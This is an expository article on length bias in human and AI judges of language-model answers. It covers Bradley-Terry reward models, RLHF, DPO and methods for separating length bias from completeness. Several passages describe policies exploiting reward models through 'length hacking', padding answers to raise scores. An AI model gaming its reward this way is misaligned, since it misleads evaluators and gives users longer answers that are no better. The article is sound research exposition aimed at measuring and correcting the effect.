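# Length Debiasing and the Confounding of Response Length with Answer Quality

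## Why judges prefer longer answers, and when they are right

People and automated judges tend to favor longer answers, and length debiasing corrects for this when developers train language models or rank them against each other. Without a correction, a model can learn to write more instead of answering better. But longer answers are often better because they include a step or a warning that a shorter answer leaves out, and a judge who prefers them for that reason is right. A correction that treats every preference for length as an error also removes the credit that longer answers earn for useful content.

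### One question, three answers

A preference pair consists of a question, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or an AI judge, meaning a language model that receives the question, the answers and instructions for comparing them. AI judges can also grade one answer at a time. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a prompt for rating an answer's "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details". A judge that follows this prompt rewards detail, which takes more words, so some of the preference for length comes from the judge's instructions.

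Suppose a cyclist asks a chatbot, "My tire went flat. I have a new inner tube. How do I change it?" There are three candidate answers.

- The short answer (30 words): "Take the wheel off, lever one side of the tire over the rim, pull out the old tube, put in the new one, refit the tire and pump it up."
- The complete answer (60 words): "Take the wheel off, lever one side of the tire over the rim and pull out the old tube. Feel around the inside of the tire and remove whatever made the hole, often a thorn or a splinter of glass, or it will puncture the new tube too. Put in the new tube, refit the tire and pump it up."
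- The padded answer (60 words): "Changing an inner tube is a handy skill, and with a little patience anyone can learn it. Take the wheel off, lever one side of the tire over the rim, pull out the old tube, put in the new one, refit the tire and pump it up. Once you have finished, you will be ready to enjoy your ride again."

The short answer omits a step the cyclist needs, since the thorn may still be in the tire. The padded answer gives the same instructions as the short one but is as long as the complete one. If a judge prefers the padded answer to the short one, the reason must be something other than the instructions, which might be the length or the cheerful tone. Length can't explain a preference for the complete answer over the padded one, because they are equally long.

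### How comparisons become a trained model

To turn labels into something a computer can optimize, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the judge picks the higher-scoring answer more often the wider the gap. The Bradley-Terry formula makes this exact:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is shorthand for the S-shaped function in the middle. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.3 gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change them. The labels therefore carry information about length only through differences between answers to the same question.

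A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers train it on many pairs in which a judge preferred answer A to answer B, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). The trained model can then score answers that no judge has seen.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer adjusts the policy, the language model in training, so that its answers earn high scores without drifting too far from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage:

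maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression x is the question, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and β is the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

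π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one.

A small length preference can have a large effect because the optimal policy depends exponentially on reward. Suppose a judge has a mild preference for length, worth 0.3 points for 30 extra words. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this judge picks the padded answer over the short one 57% of the time, which is close to chance. A reward model that fits those labels scores the padded answer 0.3 higher. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of writing the padded answer instead of the short one by e^(0.3/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of 20. With β at 0.05, the value that Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used in *Loose lips sink ships*, it is about 400. The same factor favors a complete answer with 30 words of filler over the same answer without it, so good answers get padded too. Training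 generally stops short of the optimum and developers often rescale rewards, so these figures show the direction of the effect but don't predict its size. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute what they call length hacking to a biased reward model combined with too little regularization, meaning too weak a pull toward the reference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without the separate reward model. They solved the formula for the optimal policy for r and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

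loss = −log σ( β log [π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)] )

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. If longer answers win more often than their content warrants, then making long answers more likely lowers the loss.

A reward model can still influence DPO indirectly, because developers use reward models to produce DPO's labels. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, had a reward model score five answers to each question and used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the pair. Any length bias in the reward model then passes into the labels, which don't show DPO where the bias came from.

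### Length preference and length bias

Length preference is the observed tendency to favor longer answers, whatever the reason. Length bias is the part of that preference that remains when the quality of the content is held fixed. A judge who prefers a longer answer because it is more complete is mostly showing good judgment, but preferring one that is only padded is length bias.

Much of the literature uses "length bias" for both, so it is worth checking which definition each claim uses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) defines "verbosity bias" as a judge favoring longer answers even when they are not as clear, good or accurate as shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) defines an unbiased reward model more explicitly, as one whose scores don't depend on length when correctness is fixed, though they may still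 be related to length overall. The paper tests this with triplets of a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. Its standard concerns correctness, which is easy to check for school mathematics. The cyclist's short answer is a harder case because every sentence in it is true, but it lacks completeness, which is how much of what the question calls for the answer supplies correctly.

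Researchers who work on length bias generally agree that judges can have legitimate reasons to prefer longer answers. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained policies with length as the only reward, yet they caution that length is not necessarily a spurious signal, since raters may rightly prefer longer and more informative text. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose a length correction, but in discussing its limitations they doubt that the true correlation between length and human preference is zero. They note that people tend to rate thorough explanations above vague ones, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for a long answer.

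Judges also prefer longer answers for bad reasons. Shen and colleagues suggest that annotators may favor longer text, and that a reward model then learns to use length as a shortcut because length is far easier to detect than what a person wanted.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the good reasons for preferring longer answers from the bad ones by splitting an answer's quality, as the judge perceives it, into two terms. Desirability includes qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, and it grows with length. This distinction is close to, but not the same as, the one between completeness and padding. For example, a paragraph on the history of the pneumatic tire would add information to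 the cyclist's answer, but it would be padding by the definition used here because the question doesn't call for it.

### Confounder or mediator

Completeness improves an answer, which raises its score. It also makes the answer longer, and length may raise the score by itself if it sways the judge. Padding adds length without changing the content, so it can raise the score only through this direct effect of length.

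Papers on length correction sometimes call length a confounder and sometimes a mediator. Both terms come from epidemiology and social science, and which one fits depends on the question being studied. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, define a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, such as age in a study of how Alzheimer's disease affects mortality. A mediator lies on the path from the exposure to the outcome, as diet may lie between a person's income and heart disease.

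If we want to know whether length by itself raises the score, length is the exposure and completeness is a confounder, because it causes both length and score. Length becomes a mediator when we ask how much completeness raises the score, since completeness acts partly through length. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhea in western Kenya, states the general rule that if one variable confounds the effect of a second, then the second mediates the effect of the first, and the two effects need separate regressions.

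Calling length a "confounder" is imprecise. Shen and colleagues use the term because they are asking a different question, whether a reward model's score reflects what people want. Length is correlated with the things people want and also affects the learned score, so it obscures that relationship. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which corrects a popular automatic ranking of chatbots for length, uses both "confounder" and "mediator".

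The choice matters because each reading suggests a different repair. On the confounding reading, length accompanies quality but should not affect the score, so the repair is to drive its weight to zero while keeping a measure of content. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case where this repair is exactly right. A hidden variable, user engagement, drives both the content and the length of an answer, and preference depends on content alone. In that setting, anyone can exploit a reward model that gives weight to length by inflating the word count.

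If length is treated as a mediator, the quantity to estimate is the controlled direct effect, which is the difference in score between two answers when both are fixed at the same length. Dubois and colleagues frame this as a counterfactual question about which output the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. Shinoda and colleagues attempt something similar inside the reward model by finding the neurons whose activity tracks length and setting that activity to a typical value.

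The equal-length counterfactual makes sense for the padded answer, which becomes the short answer when cut to 30 words. It is more awkward for the complete answer, which at 30 words would either lose the thorn or become a terser text that nobody wrote. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison among their limitations, as a simplifying assumption about what one wants to know. Epidemiologists call the risk overadjustment bias. *Not always towards the null* explains that it arises when an analyst adjusts for a mediator, which closes a real causal path, so the estimate no longer gives the total effect. This does no harm if everything on the path is bias, but the extra words have real value for a beginner who needs each movement spelled out, or for a user who asked for a thousand words.

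### What the labels leave open

Suppose the judge with a mild preference for length also gives 2 points for the step missing from the short answer. The complete answer then scores 2.3 points higher, 2 for the step and 0.3 for the extra words, and wins 91% of the time. The developer sees only the 91%, which would be the same if a second judge gave the step 2.3 points and ignored length, or a third gave the words 2.3 points and ignored the step. Comparing the same two answers more times would estimate the win rate more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the judges. The right length correction is 0.3 points for the first judge, zero for the second and 2.3 for the third. If the first judge did the labeling but the developer assumes it was the third, the correction leaves the two answers tied, even though the judge valued the missing step at 2 points.

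Adding the padded answer to the data helps only if the analysis keeps track of content. On average, the two 60-word answers score 1.3 points above the short one, and an analyst who looks at length alone will read that as the price of 30 words. It breaks down like this:

observed length preference = direct effect of length + value of completeness × how much completeness rises with length

or 1.3 = 0.3 + 2 × ½, since half of the long answers contain the step and the short one doesn't. Subtract the whole 1.3 from the long answers and the complete answer keeps a lead of 1 point where it deserved 2. The padded answer drops a full point below the short one, although the two give identical instructions.

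Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the usual corrections are associational, meaning that they remove the statistical dependence of the score on length, whatever produced it. They argue that isolating the causal share would take interventions or strong assumptions that preference data don't support. (They don't include completeness as a separate variable, so they count its value as a direct contribution of length to true quality, whereas in the picture above the direct effect of length is the illegitimate part.) Schuler and colleagues similarly write that in mediation studies, the role of a third variable usually can't be determined from statistics alone, so the analyst has to decide from knowledge of the subject.

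For the cyclist's question, the informative comparison is between the short answer and the padded one, which gives the same instructions at twice the length. Ordinary preference data consist of whatever answers the models happened to write, so there is little reason to expect many pairs that differ only in padding.

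## Estimating length bias from existing comparisons

Pairs that differ only in padding are rare, but an analyst can use the many available scored answers to regress score on length. The slope is easy to estimate precisely, but it equals the judge's length bias only if quality and length are uncorrelated.

### What the slope contains

Suppose a judge's score depends on an answer's quality Q and its length L:

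score = a·Q + b·L

Here a is the weight on quality, and b is the length bias. The analyst observes the score and L but not Q. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of score and length divided by the variance of length, and substituting the formula for the score gives

slope = cov(a·Q + b·L, L) / var(L) = b + a·cov(Q, L) / var(L)

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. It is how much the judge values quality, multiplied by the rate at which quality rises with length in this set of answers. For the cyclist's three answers, the formula gives 0.3 + 2 × ½ = 1.3.

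To see what goes wrong, put Q and L on a standard scale, so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one. Let a = 1, b = 0.3, and let the correlation between quality and length be 0.5. The slope is then 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. An analyst who takes all of it for bias subtracts 0.8·L from every score:

Q + 0.3·L − 0.8·L = Q − 0.5·L

The covariance of this corrected score with length is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so a check for correlation with length will not detect any bias. But if two answers are equal in quality and one is a standard deviation longer, the original judge scores the longer one 0.3 higher, while the corrected score is 0.5 lower for it. The correction has replaced a mild bias toward length with a larger bias against it. It has also lowered the score's correlation with Q from 0.98 to 0.87. For a judge with this much bias, subtracting the slope improves the score's correlation with quality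 only when the correlation between quality and length is below about 0.26.

A judge with no length bias would still produce a slope of 0.5 on these answers. The slope can also understate the bias. If longer answers tend to be worse, the second term is negative, and a correlation of −0.3 would completely cancel the bias of 0.3. So the slope is an upper bound on the bias only if longer answers are no worse on average.

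### The early RLHF experiments

Singhal and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to measure how much of the gain from RLHF comes from length. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains dialogue pairs that a model produced when prompted to be helpful or unhelpful. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, a modest preference for length. Scores from reward models trained on those labels were much more strongly tied to length. Within batches of eight generated answers, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

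They then trained policies against these reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. The within-bin gains were 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from moving answers into longer bins.

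Binning doesn't assume a linear relationship, but it has the same problem as the regression. If training teaches a policy to include a step it used to omit, the answer gets longer and moves to a higher bin, and the analysis attributes the whole improvement to length.

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away and rewarded length directly, with

reward = 1 − |length/N − 1|

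which peaks at a target length N (156 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack, 120 for RLCD). Simulated annotators, which were AI judges, compared the resulting policies with the starting model and with the policies from ordinary PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only reward, win rate against the starting model | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, win rate against ordinary PPO | 48% | 43% | 48% |
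| Longest of eight samples, win rate against the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On two of the three datasets, a reward that ignored content came close to matching a trained reward model. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest (last row of the table). On WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the policy trained on length, yet they won less often. The same was true on RLCD, with 117 tokens against 98. Training on length alone must therefore have changed something besides length, which makes it less likely that the judges were mostly rewarding longer answers. Singhal and colleagues accordingly caution that the experiment does not necessarily show a flaw in the preference judgments.

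The reward models' mistakes are better evidence of bias. When a reward model was confidently wrong about a training pair, it had nearly always picked the longer answer where the label favored the shorter one. So it was relying on length more than the labels justified. Adding training pairs in which a losing answer to the question was labeled better than a winning answer to a different question cut the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy on the labels rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. On the other two datasets, the correlation also fell without a loss of accuracy. Much of the dependence on length evidently didn't help predict the annotators' choices.

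To remove the rest of the correlation, the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every length difference. On WebGPT this brought the correlation to −0.13 and the accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. The lost accuracy may have come from imitating biased annotators or from recognizing fuller answers. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the labels were the only standard available.

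### A precise coefficient from medical judges

The problem persists even with more data and better controls, as a large recent study shows. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 medical questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to a clinical search platform. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question. The study mainly tested whether models favor their own answers, but it also estimated the effect of length. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.43). In simulated consultations with patients, the improvement ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

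The comparison is between answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and it controls for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared in the list. Without the control for model, length could correlate with rank even if judges ignored it, because the strongest model might also be the wordiest. With these controls, an answer still tended to rank higher when its model wrote more than usual relative to its competitors. The extra text may have been useful, such as a drug interaction that the other answers missed, or it may have only restated the question.

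There is also reason to expect a positive coefficient from a fair judge, because the instructions asked judges to score completeness, along with accuracy, clinical utility, source quality and verifiability. Ansari and colleagues attribute the effect to added detail, unnecessary verbosity or both. Their physician review of the answers was still incomplete, so they had no outside measure of quality. The narrow interval is around the sum b + a·cov(Q, L)/var(L).

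### Adding a measure of quality

A natural response is to measure quality and include it in the regression along with length. The coefficient on length equals b if the quality measure is exact and length varies among answers of the same quality, but both conditions are hard to meet.

*JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating professional-quality writing, is an extreme case of the second condition failing. Its outputs were constructed at three levels of quality, and the excellent outputs were the longest on average in all 30 tasks. In the original human comparisons, the longer output was the better one 99.3% of the time, and people chose the longer output 66.9% of the time. Because the longer output was so rarely the worse one, that 66.9% could reflect good judgment, a preference for length, or any mixture of the two.

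The other condition fails whenever the quality ratings contain errors. For the earlier judge, with b = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between quality and length, suppose the ratings of Q are half signal and half random noise. The length coefficient then includes some of the effect of quality that the ratings miss, and it comes out at 0.59, nearly twice the true bias.

Rating errors that depend on length are a bigger problem because they can hide the bias. Suppose the ratings come from a second AI judge that also scores answers as Q + 0.3·L. Its ratings match the first judge's scores exactly, so length has nothing left to explain and its coefficient falls to zero. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) lists among its method's assumptions that errors in the quality labels are unrelated to the surface feature under study. It adds that observational data cannot verify this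 assumption, so it asks auditors to report where the labels came from.

### What subtraction removes

Subtracting the part of a score that length predicts is called residualizing, or partialling length out. Weon and Kang derive the worked example's result in a more general form, with random noise in the score. After subtraction, the remaining score has zero correlation with the unwanted feature, regardless of how much of the quality signal was also removed. Its correlation with quality falls as quality and the feature become more closely aligned, and if they are perfectly aligned, only noise remains.

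They illustrate this with a simulated judge that weights the unwanted feature 1.2 times as heavily as quality. They measure the probability that the score ranks a good item above a bad one. Residualizing raises this probability from 0.78 to 0.95 when quality and the feature are uncorrelated, but lowers it from 0.93 to 0.74 when their correlation is 0.8. Residualizing therefore works well when the judge has a strong bias toward an irrelevant feature, but does harm when that feature is correlated with quality.

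Weon and Kang also show that an unbiased judge can look biased because of which answers are in the sample. They took programming problems with correct and buggy solutions, each in a terse version and a version with explanatory comments. Three AI judges distinguished correct from buggy code well and had no detected overall dependence on the comments. The researchers then changed only which solutions entered the sample, so that the correct ones were increasingly likely to be the commented ones. The share of a judge's score that formatting could predict rose from zero to as much as 71%, although neither the judges nor the texts had changed. When every correct solution was commented and every buggy one was terse, subtracting the predictable part lowered the judges' rate of preferring correct code by 27 to 33 percentage points.

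A slope pooled over many questions may have the wrong sign. In the same set of problems, an older reward model scored correct code 0.08 points higher when it included a description and comments. Correcting for length alone increased that advantage to 0.62, because the fitted slope was negative and removing it raised the scores of long programs. The model gave code a lower score for a single bare comment and a higher score for a full description, and one slope for length cannot represent both effects.

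Weon and Kang also tested natural data, using a question-answering dataset built from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. When they subtracted what surface features could predict, including length and word overlap with the question, agreement with the correct labels fell from 0.93 to 0.84 on the same measure as in the simulation. Agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.88 on the examples where surface features were misleading, but nobody can identify those examples without already knowing the labels.

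One way to handle this is to treat a residualized figure as a bound. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which texts people reward, such as which short stories get upvotes. They partialled out spurious features to exclude the predictive power that came from them. For the stories, accuracy fell from 0.79 toward 0.73 as they controlled for more features. They treat the adjusted value as a lower bound, which is sensible because a longer story can also be a better one, and partialling out length then removes real quality along with the spurious signal. They also note that a model that controls for length predicts people's choices among texts of similar length, which may not be the choices of interest.

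The same reasoning gives a range for length bias. In the worked example, if an analyst assumes that the judge does not dislike length and that longer answers are not worse on average, they can conclude that b is between 0 and 0.8. This range is wide compared with the correct adjustment of 0.3.

### Learning the bias during training

Instead of estimating the bias first and subtracting it afterwards, a developer can let training estimate both at once. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a bias term to the DPO loss:

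loss = −log σ(u + θ·Δ)

Here u is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss, the policy's margin in favor of the winning answer. Δ is 1 if the winning answer was longer, −1 if it was shorter, and 0 if the two were of similar length. The parameter θ is the annotators' shared preference for length, in the same log-odds units as the score. It can also vary by annotator.

The bias term changes how much each comparison affects the policy. Suppose the policy has no preference yet between two answers, and θ is 0.8. In ordinary DPO, the update has a weight of 0.5 whichever answer won. With the bias term, the weight is 0.69 if the short answer won but only 0.31 if the long one did, because the annotators' preference for longer answers already accounts for part of the long answer's win. After training, the developer keeps the policy and discards θ.

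Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset with 30,847 judgments from 227 annotators after ties are removed. They called an answer long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. The longer answer won 73% of the judgments on such pairs, which is 0.99 in log-odds. This offline estimate stayed between 0.91 and 1.05 for thresholds from 1.25 to 3, so it is a robust measure of length preference. But using it to estimate bias treats every win by a longer answer as undeserved. Training produced lower values of θ, 0.77 to 0.81 with a model of half a billion parameters and 0.69 to 0.71 with one of 8 billion.

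A theorem in the same paper shows that adding any constant c to the reward of every long answer and subtracting c from θ leaves the predicted probability of every vote unchanged. The difference, roughly 0.2 to 0.3, therefore cannot be read as the credit that longer answers earned through their content. We can tell from the votes that one annotator favors length more than another, but not how much of the taste that all annotators share is bias.

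So the votes alone can't determine θ, and in these experiments its value depended on how training ran. The policy started out equal to the reference model, while θ started at zero with its own learning rate and took up most of the shared preference before the policy did. Starting θ at 0.99 instead led to similar values, 0.78 or 0.84 depending on the version of the method, and to nearly identical policies. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but another point on the same line would have fit the votes equally well. The choice of point matters because, at the β of 0.1 used in these experiments, moving 0.2 points from θ into the reward multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the long version of an answer by about seven.

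Some attributes have a natural target. In a companion experiment, simulated annotators favored answers signed with certain names. A fair policy signs with each group of names equally often, so the developer can set the constant to reach that rate. Ferrara and colleagues say that length has no such target, because a longer answer is sometimes better. By default, their method measures bias relative to the reference model's behavior, which is not guaranteed to be right.

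For the same reason, they don't judge success by answer length. Ordinary DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer than the reference's, and the bias term removed about half of that increase, which could be too much or too little. Instead, they measure how well the policy predicts held-out votes. In one set of runs, the DPO policy predicted 64% of votes when the two answers differed markedly in length and 52% when they didn't. With a single shared bias term, the figures were 53% and 52%. They take the smaller gap as a sign that the policy no longer has the bias. But a policy that had unlearned a justified preference for fuller answers could show the same pattern, and at 52% the policy was barely better than chance at predicting votes between answers of similar length.

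In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for AI judges that rank answers by comparing pairs. They varied the assumed bias coefficient across 48 real pools of judges, and the fit to the comparisons stayed the same to four decimal places. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. A method that still returns a single estimate relies on an assumption, in this case that quality is uncorrelated with the suspect feature. Xu and colleagues found that correcting for bias under this assumption helps only when the true correlation is below a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. The same correction improved results on the LLMBar benchmark but worsened them on SummEval and Nectar.

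Both groups suggest adding information that ordinary votes lack. Ferrara and colleagues propose a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, though for length, identifying such annotators requires some agreement on how much length should count. Xu and colleagues use trusted reference items to decide whether to apply a correction. They also had judges compare different renderings of the same answer. This was the only change to data collection they studied that made it possible to estimate the bias coefficient from the comparisons themselves.

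## Experiments that change length and try to hold content fixed

Instead of searching existing data for pairs that differ only in padding, researchers can make such pairs themselves. They take an answer, have a language model lengthen or shorten it, and compare the judge's scores for the two versions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the principle behind these tests: if a change preserves an answer's facts and logic, an unbiased judge's average score stays the same. In the notation of the regression, a rewrite that changes an answer's quality by ΔQ and its length by ΔL changes the score by

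a·ΔQ + b·ΔL

If ΔQ is zero, only the length bias b can change the score. The correlation between quality and length in ordinary answers no longer matters, because the experimenter sets the length.

It is hard to change length while keeping ΔQ, the difference in quality, at zero. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample pair from its tests of length preference. The base answer takes 10 words to explain that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version takes 41 words. Much of the increase is inflated phrasing ("muscular fortification"), but the longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol. A judge may therefore prefer the longer version for its length or its extra advice, or reject it for its jargon.

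### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a method for measuring how a reward model responds to an attribute when the rewrites that change it are imperfect. The attribute can be length, sentiment or anything else a language model can change on request.

The RATE paper compares its method with two simpler ones. The naive estimator labels each answer in a dataset as long or short and subtracts the short answers' average score from the long answers' average, so it has the same problem as the regression slope. The single-rewrite estimator has a language model rewrite each answer to the opposite length and compares the result with the original. This keeps the question and topic the same, but the model also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. For example, GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, nearly always corrected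 typos, so an original with typos differs from its rewrite in polish as well as length.

For an answer that starts out short, RATE works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else.
2. Ask GPT-4o to make that long version shorter again and change nothing else.
3. Score both rewrites with the reward model and subtract the short rewrite's score from the long rewrite's.

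The calculation doesn't use the original answer's score. If the original is long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version, and the calculation still subtracts the short rewrite's score from the long rewrite's. The overall estimate is the average of these differences over all the answers.

Suppose a short answer scores s, the effect of length is τ, and GPT-4o's polish adds p. The long rewrite then scores s + τ + p, so comparing it with the original gives τ + p, which mixes the effect of polish with that of length. The short rewrite scores s + p because GPT-4o has polished it too, so the difference between the two rewrites is τ.

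One of the paper's examples is an answer to why shaking our limbs after stretching makes them feel better. The original has about 70 words and gets a reward of 0.113. GPT-4o's longer version has nearly 120 words and gets 0.127. When GPT-4o shortens that version to under 60 words, the reward rises again, to 0.138. Comparing the original with the long rewrite gives an effect of +0.013 for length, while comparing the two rewrites gives −0.011. The rewrites seem to have scored higher than the original because their prose was cleaner.

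Reber and colleagues also print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from the same dataset, ELI5, a collection of forum answers to everyday questions. When each original is compared with its rewrite, the longer text scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared with each other, the longer text scores higher in only five cases, and the average difference is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much the result can depend on which texts are compared.

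The effects of the unrequested changes cancel if two assumptions hold. The first is that the changes don't depend on whether GPT-4o is lengthening or shortening the answer. If it fixed typos only when lengthening, the method would count the fixes as an effect of length. The second is that the reward is additive, so corrected spelling is worth the same in a long answer as in a short one. Under these assumptions, and with independently sampled data and bounded rewards, Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average and that its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. They present these conditions as sufficient, to show that imperfect rewrites can yield a causal estimate.

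The assumption about direction is harder to accept for length than for most attributes, because GPT-4o may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. Double rewriting can reduce this problem. Some of what GPT-4o adds when it lengthens an answer remains when it shortens the answer again, and content that appears in both rewrites can't explain a difference between them. In one of the eight examples, the original lists "smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives, and the short rewrite still explains that these drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. However, any content that GPT-4o adds only to the long versions can still explain a difference.

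### Testing RATE where the answer is known

Reber and colleagues checked RATE in two settings where they could predict the true effect. In one, they tested whether starting a movie review with a vowel changes its score from a reward model, which it presumably doesn't. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 with its typos. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the second rewrite, which started with a vowel again. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect would be −2 points, while RATE's is zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words rose, while RATE's stayed near zero.

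In the other test, which concerned length, the researchers used a classifier that rates how positive a text is as the reward model. Length should have little effect on its output, and that effect should not depend on which reviews are in the sample. The researchers resampled movie reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell to zero. The naive estimate changed substantially as these shares shifted. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate stayed near zero and flat.

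These tests are good evidence that RATE removes confounding from the sample. They are weaker evidence that its rewrites hold content fixed, since an extra fact that is neither positive nor negative should not raise a sentiment classifier's score but could raise a reward model's.

### How much apparent length bias remained

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test. The naive estimator gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT had developed one of the models by trying to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. The new model looked like a clear improvement on the naive estimate, but RATE suggested that length bias had improved less and that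 the model might have started to penalize complexity.

The result counts against one way of measuring length bias, but it doesn't discredit every correlation between score and length. On a dataset like ELI5, the naive estimator pools answers to different questions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, preference labels don't determine whether a reward model should score one question's answers higher than another's, so part of the naive gap may reflect which questions attract long answers. Singhal and colleagues measured correlations among answers to the same question, and RATE's comparison with the naive estimator doesn't show that those correlations were artifacts too. Their study also used different reward models, which may have been more biased.

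If GPT-4o has added something useful to the longer version, a reward model should score that version higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues expect a good reward model or AI judge to favor the longer version about as often as people do. To measure human preferences, they used RATE's double rewriting to create 100 pairs that differed in length, collected three human judgments of each pair, and took the majority vote. The models they tested chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and the AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

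Human votes on the same pairs are a better baseline than an assumed 50%, because voters can credit the advice about 30 minutes of exercise if they find it useful. But people may have a length bias too, and this comparison can't detect a bias they share with models.

### Adding filler and cutting content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests separately how judges respond to padding and to missing content, using one set of answer pairs for each. In the 50 expansion pairs, each base answer is paired with a longer version that a language model wrote under instructions to elaborate without adding new facts. The base answers average 64 words and the expansions 178. In the 25 truncation pairs, a thorough answer averaging 485 words is paired with its own opening, cut at the end of a sentence to about 40% of the full length.

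Soumik measures expansion bias as the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer, minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. The judge may also call a tie, which is the expected verdict. Truncation accuracy is the share of truncation pairs in which the judge prefers the full answer. Three kinds of judge would produce these results:

| Judge | Expansion bias | Truncation accuracy |
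|---|---|---|
| Cares only about length | Strongly positive | Near 1 |
| Cares only about quality | Zero or negative | Near 1 |
| Cares about neither | Zero | About 0.5 |

A judge who chooses only by length still passes the truncation test, because the complete answer is also the longer one. Truncation pairs can therefore reveal a judge who doesn't notice missing content, but only expansion pairs can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality.

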